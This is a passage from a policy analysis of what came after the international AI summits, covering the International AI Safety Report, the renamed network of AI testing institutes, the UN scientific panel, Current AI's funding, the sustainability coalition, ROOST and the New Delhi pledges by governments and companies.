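A government that backs the report nominates a panel member and lets the writers print its name, but promises nothing about its own policy. In July 2025, Australia and the Philippines were on the list of backers without having nominated anyone. The American decision therefore removed no publicly known funding, and backers had no veto to lose. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and MIT still helped to write the report, and the large American developers still reviewed it.

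The report carries less authority without US backing. Most of the leading developers are American, and their government can now treat the findings as other people's opinion. China stayed on the panel. The decision did not extend to the summits themselves, since the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration later the same month.

### The institutes' network and its joint tests

The Seoul leaders promised less about the network than Britain had promised about the report. In the text reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They set no date and named no coordinator. They listed steps that their cooperation "may include":

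- exchanging evaluations or creating them together
- sharing information about models' capabilities and risks
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- setting up shared technical resources

The parties to the Seoul statement of intent had their network within six months. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), issued at the network's launch in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, refers directly to the Seoul text, so its link to the summit is much easier to show than that of most secondary texts. The founding members were institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. Germany and Italy, which had both agreed to the statement of intent, take part only through the EU. The membership was unchanged in July 2026, and neither China nor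 India, the host of the latest summit, belongs to the network.

The members have run three joint testing exercises. For the first, which they presented at the launch, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. They measured its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and how often it invented details when answering from a supplied text. They wanted to find out why different teams get different results from the same model, and the cause was often small choices in how they set up the test.

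The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The participants chose two open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Human reviewers and a separate AI model both judged whether each answer was acceptable, so that the team could compare their judgments.

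The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied between languages and types of harm. The finding about the judge is arguably more useful, because an evaluator who relies on automated grading could conclude that a model is safe when the judge has missed its failures. The participants also found that literal translation was not enough, since a prompt about fraud, for example, has to describe a fraud that people in that country would recognise. The exercise tested only two models, so it can't establish how common the problem is, but institutes elsewhere can use it to decide what to check.

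The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders of the exercise and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants. The United States, where Donald Trump had just returned to office, was the only network member not listed. It was also missing from the list of participants in the third exercise, which tested AI agents later in 2025. In that exercise, the Singaporean institute led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British one led tests on cybersecurity. The teams focused on problems of method and gave little weight to the models' scores.

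### A network without "safety" in its name

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the "re-focus" to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also became the network's coordinator.

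A simpler explanation is political. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, so the old title no longer described two of the most important members. The American government could also accept a title about measurement at a time when it was refusing to endorse the safety report.

If the aim was to keep the Americans, it worked. In February 2026 the network published eight points its members agreed on, and NIST, the American standards agency, also issued them in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Most of the points are hard to argue with, such as that evaluators should decide what to measure before they start and report enough detail for others to repeat the test. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK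 AISI), also lists five questions that the discussions left open. One is whether an evaluation should rest on a "risk model", an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. It is striking that this was still unsettled, given that the founders presented the network in 2024 as a new phase of cooperation on AI safety.

Members later published papers on three of the five questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first when time and money are short.

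The network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, released its first full guidance document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) is a manual for "third-party evaluators", meaning testers who do not work for the developer and need not work for a government. It draws heavily on earlier American guidance from NIST.

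The most practical advice concerns "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to show what it can do. A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, because the prompt confused it or because it refused to answer. To find the upper limit of its ability, an evaluator should adjust the prompts over several runs and record each change and its effect. The scoring has to stay the same throughout, or the results for different models can't be compared. If a second AI model does the grading, the evaluator should check a sample of its grades against human judgement, a lesson also drawn from the multilingual exercise.

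The document is sound on what it covers, but it leaves out most of the tests that matter for severe risks. To test for the dangers the Seoul ministers named, evaluators would need human uplift studies, such as a trial comparing novices with and without the model, and propensity evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do. NAAIMES excludes both from the document's scope, along with attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results.

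It makes sense to begin with automated tests, the easy part, because new evaluators are likely to run them first and an institute that can't do them properly shouldn't attempt a study of biological weapons. The members have said they will pay particular attention to agents next. But the manual took 20 months to appear, and it is written as much for businesses deciding whether to adopt AI as for governments worried about catastrophe.

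### The UN's scientific panel

Since 2026, a larger body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has operated alongside the safety report. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. It grew out of the Global Digital Compact and the work of an earlier UN advisory body, not the summits.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | chair's statement, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
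| Experts | writers chosen by the chair, advisers nominated by governments | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
| Subject | emerging risks of general-purpose AI | opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN technology office, with staff from other UN agencies |
| United States | left off the panel list in 2026 | voted against the appointments |

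More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The UN reported that the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The resolution creating the panel had passed by consensus six months before the vote.

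Britain voted for the appointments and asked the panel to agree on and publish rules for writing its reports and managing differences of opinion, as the British government had done for the safety report in 2024. The request was reasonable, because critics soon questioned the panel's openness. Contributors to Tech Policy Press argued that the panel's first report did not establish its independence, and they wanted each member's interests published individually.

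The two projects share people as well as a subject. Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was on the safety report's advisory panel in 2025. Bengio and colleagues built the 2026 safety report around an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose the wrong measures but those that wait for proof may act too late. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, describes much the same problem and warns that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities.

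The UN report is much broader, though, covering seven areas that include agriculture, the economy, human rights and child safety. A reader who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon will probably get more from the safety report, while a finance or education ministry may prefer the UN's. The case for keeping both depends on their serving different readers, and on Bengio and others having time to do similar work for each.

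The UN presents its panel as different from "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". Ressa drew a sharper contrast with the summits when she told the member states that had created the panel, "It's not a summit. It's not a communiqué. It's a body with a mandate", according to a UN transcript. The safety report is hardly a one-off after two full editions, but it has no permanent mandate, whereas the panel can in principle continue regardless of who governs Britain.

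### Survival, output and influence

The report and the network both rely on British staff, so a cut to the British budget could seriously damage both. In January 2025 the UK government committed to running the report's secretariat until countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home", and said that talks at the UN and among the institutes would help decide where. A year later, 9 of the 14 people named as secretariat staff worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other five were at Mila, which had the British contract. The AI Security Institute also represents Britain, which coordinates the network.

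So far this has not happened. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government started the report, and Labour kept funding it. Kanishka Narayan, the Labour minister for AI, praised international cooperation in his foreword to the 2026 edition and did not mention who had started the report. Changes of government have altered the purposes of these institutions more than they have threatened their existence. The network is the clearer example, since it kept every member by giving up part of its original aim. Someone who cares mainly about severe risks might reasonably consider that a loss, even though the network would count as a success on any list of summit results that have survived.

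The hardest test for the safety report is whether it influences decisions. The Seoul leaders set a standard for this when they wrote that they intended to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". They went further than welcoming the report by stating what it was for.

There is good evidence that governments have circulated the report, but this evidence does not show that it changed any ministry's position. Panel members committed to promoting its findings in their own countries, and Australia has republished both key updates and has a page on the 2026 edition. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that the report would help shape national strategies, and he drew attention to its discussion of dangerous capability thresholds.

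The report has had a more visible effect on research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists problems that scientists think most need work, which its organisers compiled from proposals in the safety report and similar documents. Government representatives took part, along with researchers from American and Chinese universities. Chatham House also credits the safety report with helping to take the politics out of the science, which seems plausible in China's case, although the United States did not stay on the panel.

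Cases in which a government changed its policy because of the report are much harder to find, partly because the report deliberately makes no recommendations and officials can use its evidence without citing it. The second half of the Seoul standard, the leaders' aim of aligning their policies, is easier to check. Despite a shared account of the science, EU and US policies on frontier AI have moved further apart since 2024, with legal duties in the EU and voluntary reviews in the United States.

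The network has even less influence, at least on governments. Its manual may well improve the work of private testers, and its exercises have taught smaller institutes methods they would have struggled to develop alone. The Seoul leaders had also mentioned sharing information about models, but there is no public sign that the network, which Britain was coordinating, had any part in the September 2026 dispute over British testers' access to American models, or in ending it.

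## The funds, coalitions and observatories launched in Paris

The safety report and the institutes' network both grew out of text that governments had already agreed on. In Paris, the organisations mostly came first. Founders set them up and announced them at the summit, and the signatories of the headline statement welcomed some of them. France grouped about 60 deliverables under the name "Paris actions for AI", according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025).

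Five days before the summit, President Macron's envoy, Anne Bouverot, told a parliamentary committee to expect two concrete initiatives: a foundation for public-interest AI and a coalition for sustainable AI. In the record of that hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), she describes the coalition as covering both work and the environment. The coalition that France launched the following week covers only the environment, and a separate network of observatories covers work.

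| Organisation | Who launched it | Form | Money at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | the French government, foundations and companies | non-profit | $400 million announced |
| Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI | France and two UN agencies | informal coalition | none |
| ROOST | technology companies and donors | non-profit | over $27 million raised |
| Observatory on AI and energy | International Energy Agency (IEA) | project of an existing agency | none in the Paris statement |
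| Observatories on AI and work | signatories of the Paris statement | network | none in the Paris statement |

### Current AI and its founders

Current AI funds and builds AI tools for public use. Martin Tisné, who runs the philanthropic group AI Collaborative, founded it during the summit and chairs its board. *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (Current AI, 2025) lists the core partners as AI Collaborative, the French government, Google, Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations.

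They promised to widen access to datasets in fields such as health and education, support open tools and standards, and develop ways to audit AI systems. Tisné argued that developers were running out of data on the public web, so progress would depend on opening up other sources. In an interview with TechCrunch, reposted by The Living Library, he said the money could support, for example, work on cancer and long COVID.

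The launch release also lists nine "country partners": Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The French foreign ministry later counted ten governments, including India, that had signed a charter to support the partnership and defend AI in the public interest. They can do both without contributing money. France is the only country that is also a core partner. Italy, which had reserved its decision before the summit, is not on the launch list.

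Accounts of Current AI's legal form differ. Clara Chappaz, then the French minister for AI, called it a mixed public and private foundation in March 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). Tisné's biography on the website of the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a think tank, calls it an association. Under French law, a foundation's founders irrevocably dedicate assets to its purpose, while an association needs members but no starting capital. "Association" is probably correct, since a founder's biography is more likely to be exact than a minister's speech.

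### From $400 million announced to $3.2 million awarded

Public figures are available for only some stages of Current AI's funding: the money announced, committed in signed agreements, transferred, and spent.

| Stage | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year fundraising target | $2.5 billion | set in February 2025 |
| Announced | $400 million | February 2025 |
| Described as committed | over $400 million, including €100 million from France | July 2026 |
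| Legally committed | no public figure | |
| Received | no public figure | |
| Awarded in first grants | $3.2 million | June 2026 |

The partnership "aims to raise" $2.5 billion, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*, but some politicians took this target for money already raised. At the hearing with Bouverot, the committee's chairman, Bruno Fuchs, described a foundation endowed with €2.5 billion over five years.

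Chappaz and the French foreign ministry also gave the $400 million as €400 million. The two amounts differed by only a few per cent at the time, but a fund with signed agreements would normally have a known total in a known currency.

"Committed" is ambiguous too. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reported in July 2026 that total commitments had passed $400 million, without separating signed agreements from pledges. The total had apparently barely grown in a year, since Current AI (2025) already described itself as "backed by over $400 million" in July 2025. Seventeen months into its five-year timeline, Current AI had commitments for about a sixth of its target.

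France's contribution to Current AI is the only one with a published amount. The Next Web reports that the French government "seeded" Current AI with €100 million, which suggests that at least part of the money has arrived. The Next Web doesn't give payment dates.

Current AI awarded its first grants, worth $3.2 million, sixteen months after the launch. They went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon and amount to 0.8 per cent of the commitments. Current AI's total spending must be higher because it also has staff and products of its own, but the recipients may not yet have received or used all of the grant money.

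A new fund shouldn't spend everything in its first year. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, wrote that the backers had joined forces to "endow" Current AI, and Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* also refers to a $400 million endowment. An endowment is capital that an institution invests so that it can spend the returns. If Current AI really had one and spent 4 per cent of it each year, it would spend $16 million a year, five times its first round of grants. The start was slow partly because the founders announced the money before they had a permanent team. They appointed an interim committee in May 2025 and were still looking for a first chief executive that July.

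### What Current AI has built

The chief executive they eventually chose, Ayah Bdeir, had led AI strategy at Mozilla. Bdeir describes the aim as a "public option" for AI and has started with languages that commercial models serve badly. The first grants pay for datasets covering more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon territory it comes from, and tools for auditing AI systems. These grants fit the launch promises on data and accountability fairly well, although the medical research in Tisné's pitch has yet to appear.

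Current AI also develops products with partners. It made Suno Sutra, a handheld device that can run AI offline in 22 of India's languages, with an Indian government body for languages, according to The Next Web. Other developers can build on the design. Current AI has also agreed with Sakana AI, a Japanese company that supported the launch, to develop open tools for Japanese and for neglected languages in poorer countries.

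The most ambitious product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that Current AI and nine other organisations built in seven weeks and released in Geneva in July 2026. Current AI compared the available open models on criteria such as data origin, openness and command of languages. It chose Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. Alpha Chat shows users how much time and energy they have used, lets them delete all their data with one click and does not present itself as a person.

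Current AI can evidently bring open-source developers together quickly, but the Swiss institutions had already done the expensive work of training Apertus. Alpha Chat is a prototype, still far from a service that the public relies on. It is the first milestone in a twelve-month project, which cannot be judged fairly until 2027.

The French government continues to work with Current AI, but the terms are unclear. In May 2026, the General Secretariat for Investment's *France 2030* (2026) announced a "strategic partnership" with Current AI for a programme supporting AI projects in Africa, but the next sentence calls the partnership a "potential collaboration".

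### What joining the sustainability coalition requires

France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) lead the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI. It began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, ten countries and five international organisations, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Britain probably joined in some form, since it said it had signed a sustainability agreement at the summit.

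Companies, associations and research institutes join the Coalition for Sustainable AI as members, while governments and international organisations can register their support. The text they endorse, quoted in AI Magazine's *Revealed*, affirms "our collective commitment" to using AI for environmental goals. The coalition wants better methods for reporting and reducing AI's environmental effects, but it sets no limit on a member's emissions, electricity or water use. Membership carries "no binding nor financial commitment", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Data center operators, suppliers, and chip designers form Coalition for Sustainable AI*.

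A member could therefore double its electricity use without breaking any promise. A company that joins gains some good publicity, access to other members and perhaps a say in later projects. The main condition is sharing the coalition's vision, which a company can do on the day it joins. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Members & Supporters* lists Nvidia, IBM, Baidu, Mistral AI and the oil company TotalEnergies among the companies.

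Despite the coalition's easy terms, the big AI developers and cloud providers were missing from its launch, as Panettieri (2025) pointed out in *Coalition for Sustainable AI Shows Promise*. The coalition's list still does not include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. Their absence weakens the usual defence of undemanding coalitions, which is that they attract the companies whose conduct matters most.

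The Coalition for Sustainable AI had nearly 140 partners by May 2025 and has grown since. Its presentation *2026 New comers* reports about 220 members and 23 supporting countries and international organisations. It also describes a members' directory, briefings on opportunities and two networking events outside France. The stated goal for 2026 was to increase the "use and usefulness" of these tools, which suggests that members had not used them much.

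The Coalition for Sustainable AI's coordinators mapped existing international projects to avoid duplicating them, then invited members to join new workstreams, according to its *Call for expressions of interest for new workstreams*.

The Coalition for Sustainable AI's most substantial output is a plan to coordinate technical standards for measuring AI's environmental impact. Without agreed methods, comparisons mean little. A French foreign ministry memo repeats an estimate that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as ten Google searches, but the answer depends on the model, the hardware and which parts of the process are counted. Experts from three standards bodies, the ITU, ISO and IEEE, published a first document around the Paris summit and an update, the coalition's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), for the New Delhi summit.

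This could be useful, since a government that later wants companies to report their energy use will need a method. The French environment ministry started the project in October 2024, four months before the coalition existed, so the coalition can take some credit for the update and for publicising the work, but not for the idea.

### ROOST

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that gives online platforms free software for dealing with child abuse material and other harmful content. Its backers included Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox. Small platforms, unlike large ones, often can't afford to build such software. In an article excerpted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, Fatima Faisal Khan argued that ready-made tools would save safety teams from "reinventing the wheel".

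ROOST announced its two main products, Osprey and Coop, in July 2025. With Osprey, a platform's staff write rules to detect suspicious behaviour. The software checks events such as new posts or accounts against the rules as they happen, and investigators can then look for patterns. Coop organises the next stage, in which human moderators review flagged material and decide what to do.

Discord built Osprey and donated it to ROOST, and ROOST acquired the technology for Coop from a company called Cove. Because ROOST didn't write either tool from scratch, platforms soon had software that had already been tested. Osprey now processes more than 50 million events a day at platforms including Bluesky, a social network, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*. In June 2026, ROOST announced a version of Coop ready for everyday use in *Coop 1.0*.

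The 50 million figure comes from ROOST and measures the software's workload, not the number of children protected. Osprey handles many kinds of abuse, and Discord was using it before ROOST existed. Still, other companies now depend on it, which is harder to achieve than publishing code. ROOST started with about a fifteenth of the money announced for Current AI and has achieved more so far, partly because it had a narrower task and took over finished products.

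The summit's contribution to ROOST is hard to isolate. The summit gave the organisation publicity and a launch date, but the companies and donors could have set it up anyway.

### The two observatories

The Paris signatories used the headline statement to welcome an observatory on AI's energy impact, to be run with the International Energy Agency. This was among the easier promises to keep because the IEA already had staff, a budget and long experience of collecting energy statistics. The agency opened its Energy and AI Observatory in April 2025, two months after the summit, alongside a major report on energy and AI. The observatory covers the electricity that data centres consume and how energy companies use AI.

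An observatory can improve estimates, but the Paris statement does not require companies to give it their data. This matters most for the large cloud providers, which have the best data and are not members of the sustainability coalition.

The network of observatories on AI and work had a weaker start. The signatories recognised a need to share knowledge about AI's effects on jobs through such a network, so that governments could better anticipate changes in workplaces and training. They named no members, coordinator or deadline. A country whose institute already studies the labour market could say it was taking part without doing anything new.

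The most definite follow-up is in France, where, according to the foreign ministry, the labour ministry tracks the summit's results on the future of work and runs webinars on AI in the workplace. This is reasonable work for a national ministry but falls well short of an international network.

### The declaration on weapons

Governments also used the summit to issue a separate declaration on weapons, which the main statement did not cover. The French presidency published the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems on 11 February 2025. About 25 governments endorsed it, not including the United States, China or Russia.

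The signatories affirmed that people remain responsible for the use of force and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. They would not authorise an autonomous weapon to make life-and-death decisions completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

This commitment is closer to a real limit than anything in the sustainability coalition, because it rules out a type of conduct. However, its scope depends on how governments interpret "completely". If an operator switches on a weapon that then selects and attacks targets for several hours, a government could argue that the initial decision, or the ability to switch the weapon off, keeps it under human control. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, since armed forces rarely reveal how their weapons choose targets.

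The declaration did not create an organisation to continue its work. Three months later, the French foreign ministry left the declaration out of its account of the summit's results. The ministry's arms-control staff handle military AI, while other officials handle the summit's civilian projects. This division may explain the omission, but it also means that the declaration had little connection to the rest of the summit's follow-up.

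### Announcements in place of rules?

Launching new organisations can look like a way to avoid regulation. Google could help fund Current AI and ROOST without accepting new limits on its own models, and France could present a long list of results from a summit that produced no risk thresholds. A month after the summit, Chappaz cited the foundation and the coalition as achievements while promising French legislators that she would apply the EU's AI Act in a way "favourable to innovation".

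At the hearing before the summit, a French legislator asked what had become of Bloom, an open AI model that about a thousand researchers had built with French public support. Fuchs pressed Bouverot on whether it still existed, remarking that people can make dazzling announcements, "but what is the reality?" Bouverot replied that it did and was still available on Hugging Face.

The founders would answer that regulation and public investment serve different purposes. A law can stop a company from taking a community's language data without permission, but it can't produce a good dataset for that language. Bdeir says that large companies build multilingual models to expand their markets "regardless of consent or context", and that some Indigenous languages entered training data through missionaries' Bible translations before the communities had consented. On whether $3.2 million could make a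 difference, Bdeir said that "scale is not always the measure", according to The Next Web.

That defence is fair for a small language project but less convincing for a public alternative to commercial AI, because training and running models is expensive. The private investment in French AI infrastructure announced around the same summit came to €109 billion, more than 250 times Current AI's commitments. That money was also planned rather than spent, but even a small part of it would far exceed what Current AI has.

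The criticism that these organisations replaced regulation also holds only if regulation was a realistic alternative. A summit cannot pass laws, and the AI Act was already in force, so France did not give up a law to launch them. The criticism fails most clearly for ROOST, because a legal duty to remove abusive material does little if a small platform has no means of finding it.

The criticism is strongest for the sustainability coalition. Its founders could have asked every company that joined to publish its annual electricity and water use, which would have needed no legislation and given outsiders figures to check. Some members might have refused to join on those terms, but the largest cloud providers stayed out even without them.

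## The working-group documents and company pledges of New Delhi

The Paris summit led mostly to new organisations, while the New Delhi summit led mostly to documents. India's seven working groups wrote a charter, several sets of principles, and plans for shared platforms. In addition, 13 AI companies made two joint pledges. About 90 countries endorsed the declaration that mentions the groups' work, but only about a quarter as many put their names to the charter.

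### What the seven groups wrote

*From Dialogue to Deployment* (Kulkarni, 2026) lists the documents and gives the number of endorsers for four of them. The article appeared in Organiser, an Indian nationalist weekly, and is enthusiastic about the summit, but its counts are believable because a writer who wanted to flatter the host is unlikely to have invented such low ones. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, gives a slightly different count for the charter.

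| Working group | Document or platform | What it is | Its own endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | charter | 22 countries (Kulkarni) or 25 countries and organisations (Singh and colleagues) |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | online library of AI projects | no count given |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons | shared repository of tools, benchmarks and good practice | no count given |
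| Secure and trusted AI | Guidance Note on AI Governance | advice for governments | 22 countries |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | network | no count given |
| Access for social empowerment | Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI | platform for exchanging knowledge | no count given |
| Human capital | Guiding Principles for Skilling and Reskilling in the Age of AI | guiding principles | 24 countries and organisations |
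| Human capital | AI workforce development playbook | playbook | no count given |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding Principles on Resilient, Innovative and Efficient AI | guiding principles | 22 countries |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Playbook on Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure | playbook | no count given |

A government can endorse a charter or a set of principles to state what it intends to do. A playbook is practical advice, which officials can use without anyone's agreement. A platform needs someone to run it and pay for it, so endorsements from many governments would be weak evidence that it will succeed.

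Five "expert engagement groups" worked alongside the seven working groups. Kulkarni credits them with recommendations on AI and climate and with a "New Deal for Data", which proposes that regulators punish actual harms instead of keeping data scarce. The declaration mentions neither text. Governments with strict privacy laws would probably have been reluctant to acknowledge the data proposal even in neutral terms.

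### The charter, the efficiency principles and the Impact Commons

According to the declaration text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the charter has three aims: wider access to the basic resources for building AI, support for innovation that suits local needs, and AI ecosystems that can withstand shocks. The basic resources include computing power, datasets and open-source models. Countries are to pursue the three aims "while respecting national laws".

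The charter's reasoning is economic. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomes the charter's focus on diffusion because the long-term gains from a general-purpose technology come more from its spread through the economy than from frontier research. On this view, a country without a frontier developer can still benefit from AI, provided its companies and public services can afford to use it.

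Neither the declaration's endorsers nor Singh and colleagues attach an amount of computing power, a price or a date to the three aims. The omission matters because the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. Whether access widens depends mainly on what the owners of that infrastructure offer, and on what terms. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* similarly complains that governments gave little idea in the declaration of how they would close gaps in infrastructure, computing capacity or capital while "democratising" AI.

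The two counts of the charter's endorsers are probably compatible. Kulkarni counts countries, while Singh and colleagues also count international organisations, so three organisations would explain the difference. Late signatures could explain it too.

The principles on efficient AI are easier to test against a government's conduct. Their endorsers, including India, promote "resource-conscious" and "energy-efficient" systems and support developing metrics for AI's efficiency, particularly its use of energy and water. Adarsh Ranjan, writing in Singh and colleagues' collection, calls the principles an international commitment to a normative standard and argues that India should now write sustainability conditions into its data-centre policy.

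Ranjan reports that India's data centres used an estimated 150 billion litres of water in 2025 and may use 358 billion by 2030, and that most of them are in cities already short of water. At the same summit, the Reliance and Adani groups announced a combined $210 billion of investment, largely in data centres. Ranjan finds no binding sustainability requirements for this expansion. Calling voluntary principles a "commitment" is generous, but a rule requiring Indian data centres to publish their water use would be good evidence that the government took the principles seriously.

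The Global AI Impact Commons is the most developed of the platforms. It is a public website of AI projects that have already measurably benefited people such as farmers, students or patients. Each entry uses a standard format to describe the project's outcomes, partners and measures of impact, and the technology, money and staff another country would need to copy it. Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh, in the same Carnegie India collection, give the example of Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. According to its entry, the tool succeeded partly because its resource needs are modest and India has a common-law system. Many African countries share that system, and courts there are now trying the tool.

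This could help a ministry decide what to buy. But a library of successes does not show how often similar projects fail. Mittal and Singh suggest adding "failure stories" about projects that missed their goals, harmed users or closed. They also warn that the site would become an unreliable archive without continuous checks on new submissions, a permanent institution behind it and stable funding.

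### What "taking note" commits a government to

The New Delhi endorsers chose their verbs carefully. They "take note of" the charter, the Impact Commons, the science network, the texts on skills and the infrastructure playbook, and they "recognize the development of" the Trusted AI Commons. They use their strongest wording for the efficiency principles, which they recognise "would guide us towards development of resilient and efficient AI systems".

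The "us" in the declaration covers all 92 of its endorsers, although only 22 countries endorsed the principles directly. A government that ignored the principles would contradict its own statement of what guides it, but nobody could name a specific act it had failed to carry out.

A government that endorsed only the declaration has acknowledged that the other documents exist, but it has no duty to join, use or pay for any of them. Its own promises in the declaration, such as fostering shared understanding, are too vague to check. Perhaps the main practical effect of endorsing it is that the government would now look odd attacking the other documents as illegitimate.

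Countries that liked a document could endorse it separately, but readers easily mistake noting for endorsing, including people who follow the summits professionally:

- Harvard's Ash Center describes the charter as endorsed by the signatories of the declaration, which would give it about four times its real number of endorsers.
- The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's note for businesses, lists the charter among the declaration's deliverables as "committing nations" to expand affordable access.
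- Research ICT Africa writes that 88 signatories committed themselves to formally adopting frameworks for "interoperable, sovereign AI" and cross-border digital public infrastructure. The declaration contains no such commitment.

The documents may also have lost some of their original wording in the effort to reach broad agreement. Tejas Bharadwaj, writing for Carnegie India, counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 at Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The working group on trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing and evaluation in the Global South. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose, so the project seems to have been kept under a name that more governments would accept.

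### The two company pledges

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he promises two commitments but then introduces a third and a fourth, which repeat parts of the second.

In the first pledge, companies commit to publishing statistics on how people use AI, based on anonymised and aggregated usage data, either directly or through international collaborations (Kumar, 2026, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*). A company might sort millions of conversations by task, remove anything that identifies the user and report what share concerned programming, teaching or legal work. Governments could use the results to plan for changes in jobs, skills and productivity.

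Under the second pledge, companies are to strengthen the evaluation of AI systems across languages, cultures and real-world uses. They will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for languages that existing tests cover poorly. The Indian government left companies "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

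Kulkarni counts 13 companies, as do Singh and colleagues. The Asia Group names 11 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from North America, and BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India. All seven North American companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and none of the 11 is Chinese.

Under the first pledge, companies are to publish their insights by the next summit, according to both Kulkarni and The Asia Group. That summit is in Geneva in June 2027. Vaishnaw did not mention the deadline in the speech, and neither account gives a deadline for the work on languages.

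The reporting arrangements are looser. The Asia Group expects companies to describe their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary scheme set up by the G7 and run by the OECD. Developers taking part answer questions about how they manage AI. A second version of the framework is in preparation, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Using the framework would save companies from filling in an additional report, but they would face no penalty for not reporting.

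Nolan's article uses the term "safety commitments" loosely for the pledges, which, unlike the Seoul text, don't require a company to set a limit on any risk or halt anything. The second pledge could still help with safety if companies test their safeguards as well as their models' fluency, since the safety institutes' 2025 joint exercise found that safeguards work better in some languages than in others.

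The first pledge is easier to check, since a company will either have published usage statistics by June 2027 or not. But each company has data only on its own customers and can choose its own categories, so a labour ministry might end up with a dozen reports that it cannot combine. A common list of occupations and a breakdown by country would make the data much more useful, and the companies could agree on both before Geneva.

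### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic reports its progress on a public page, updated on 23 July 2026, that links two areas of its work to the New Delhi pledges.

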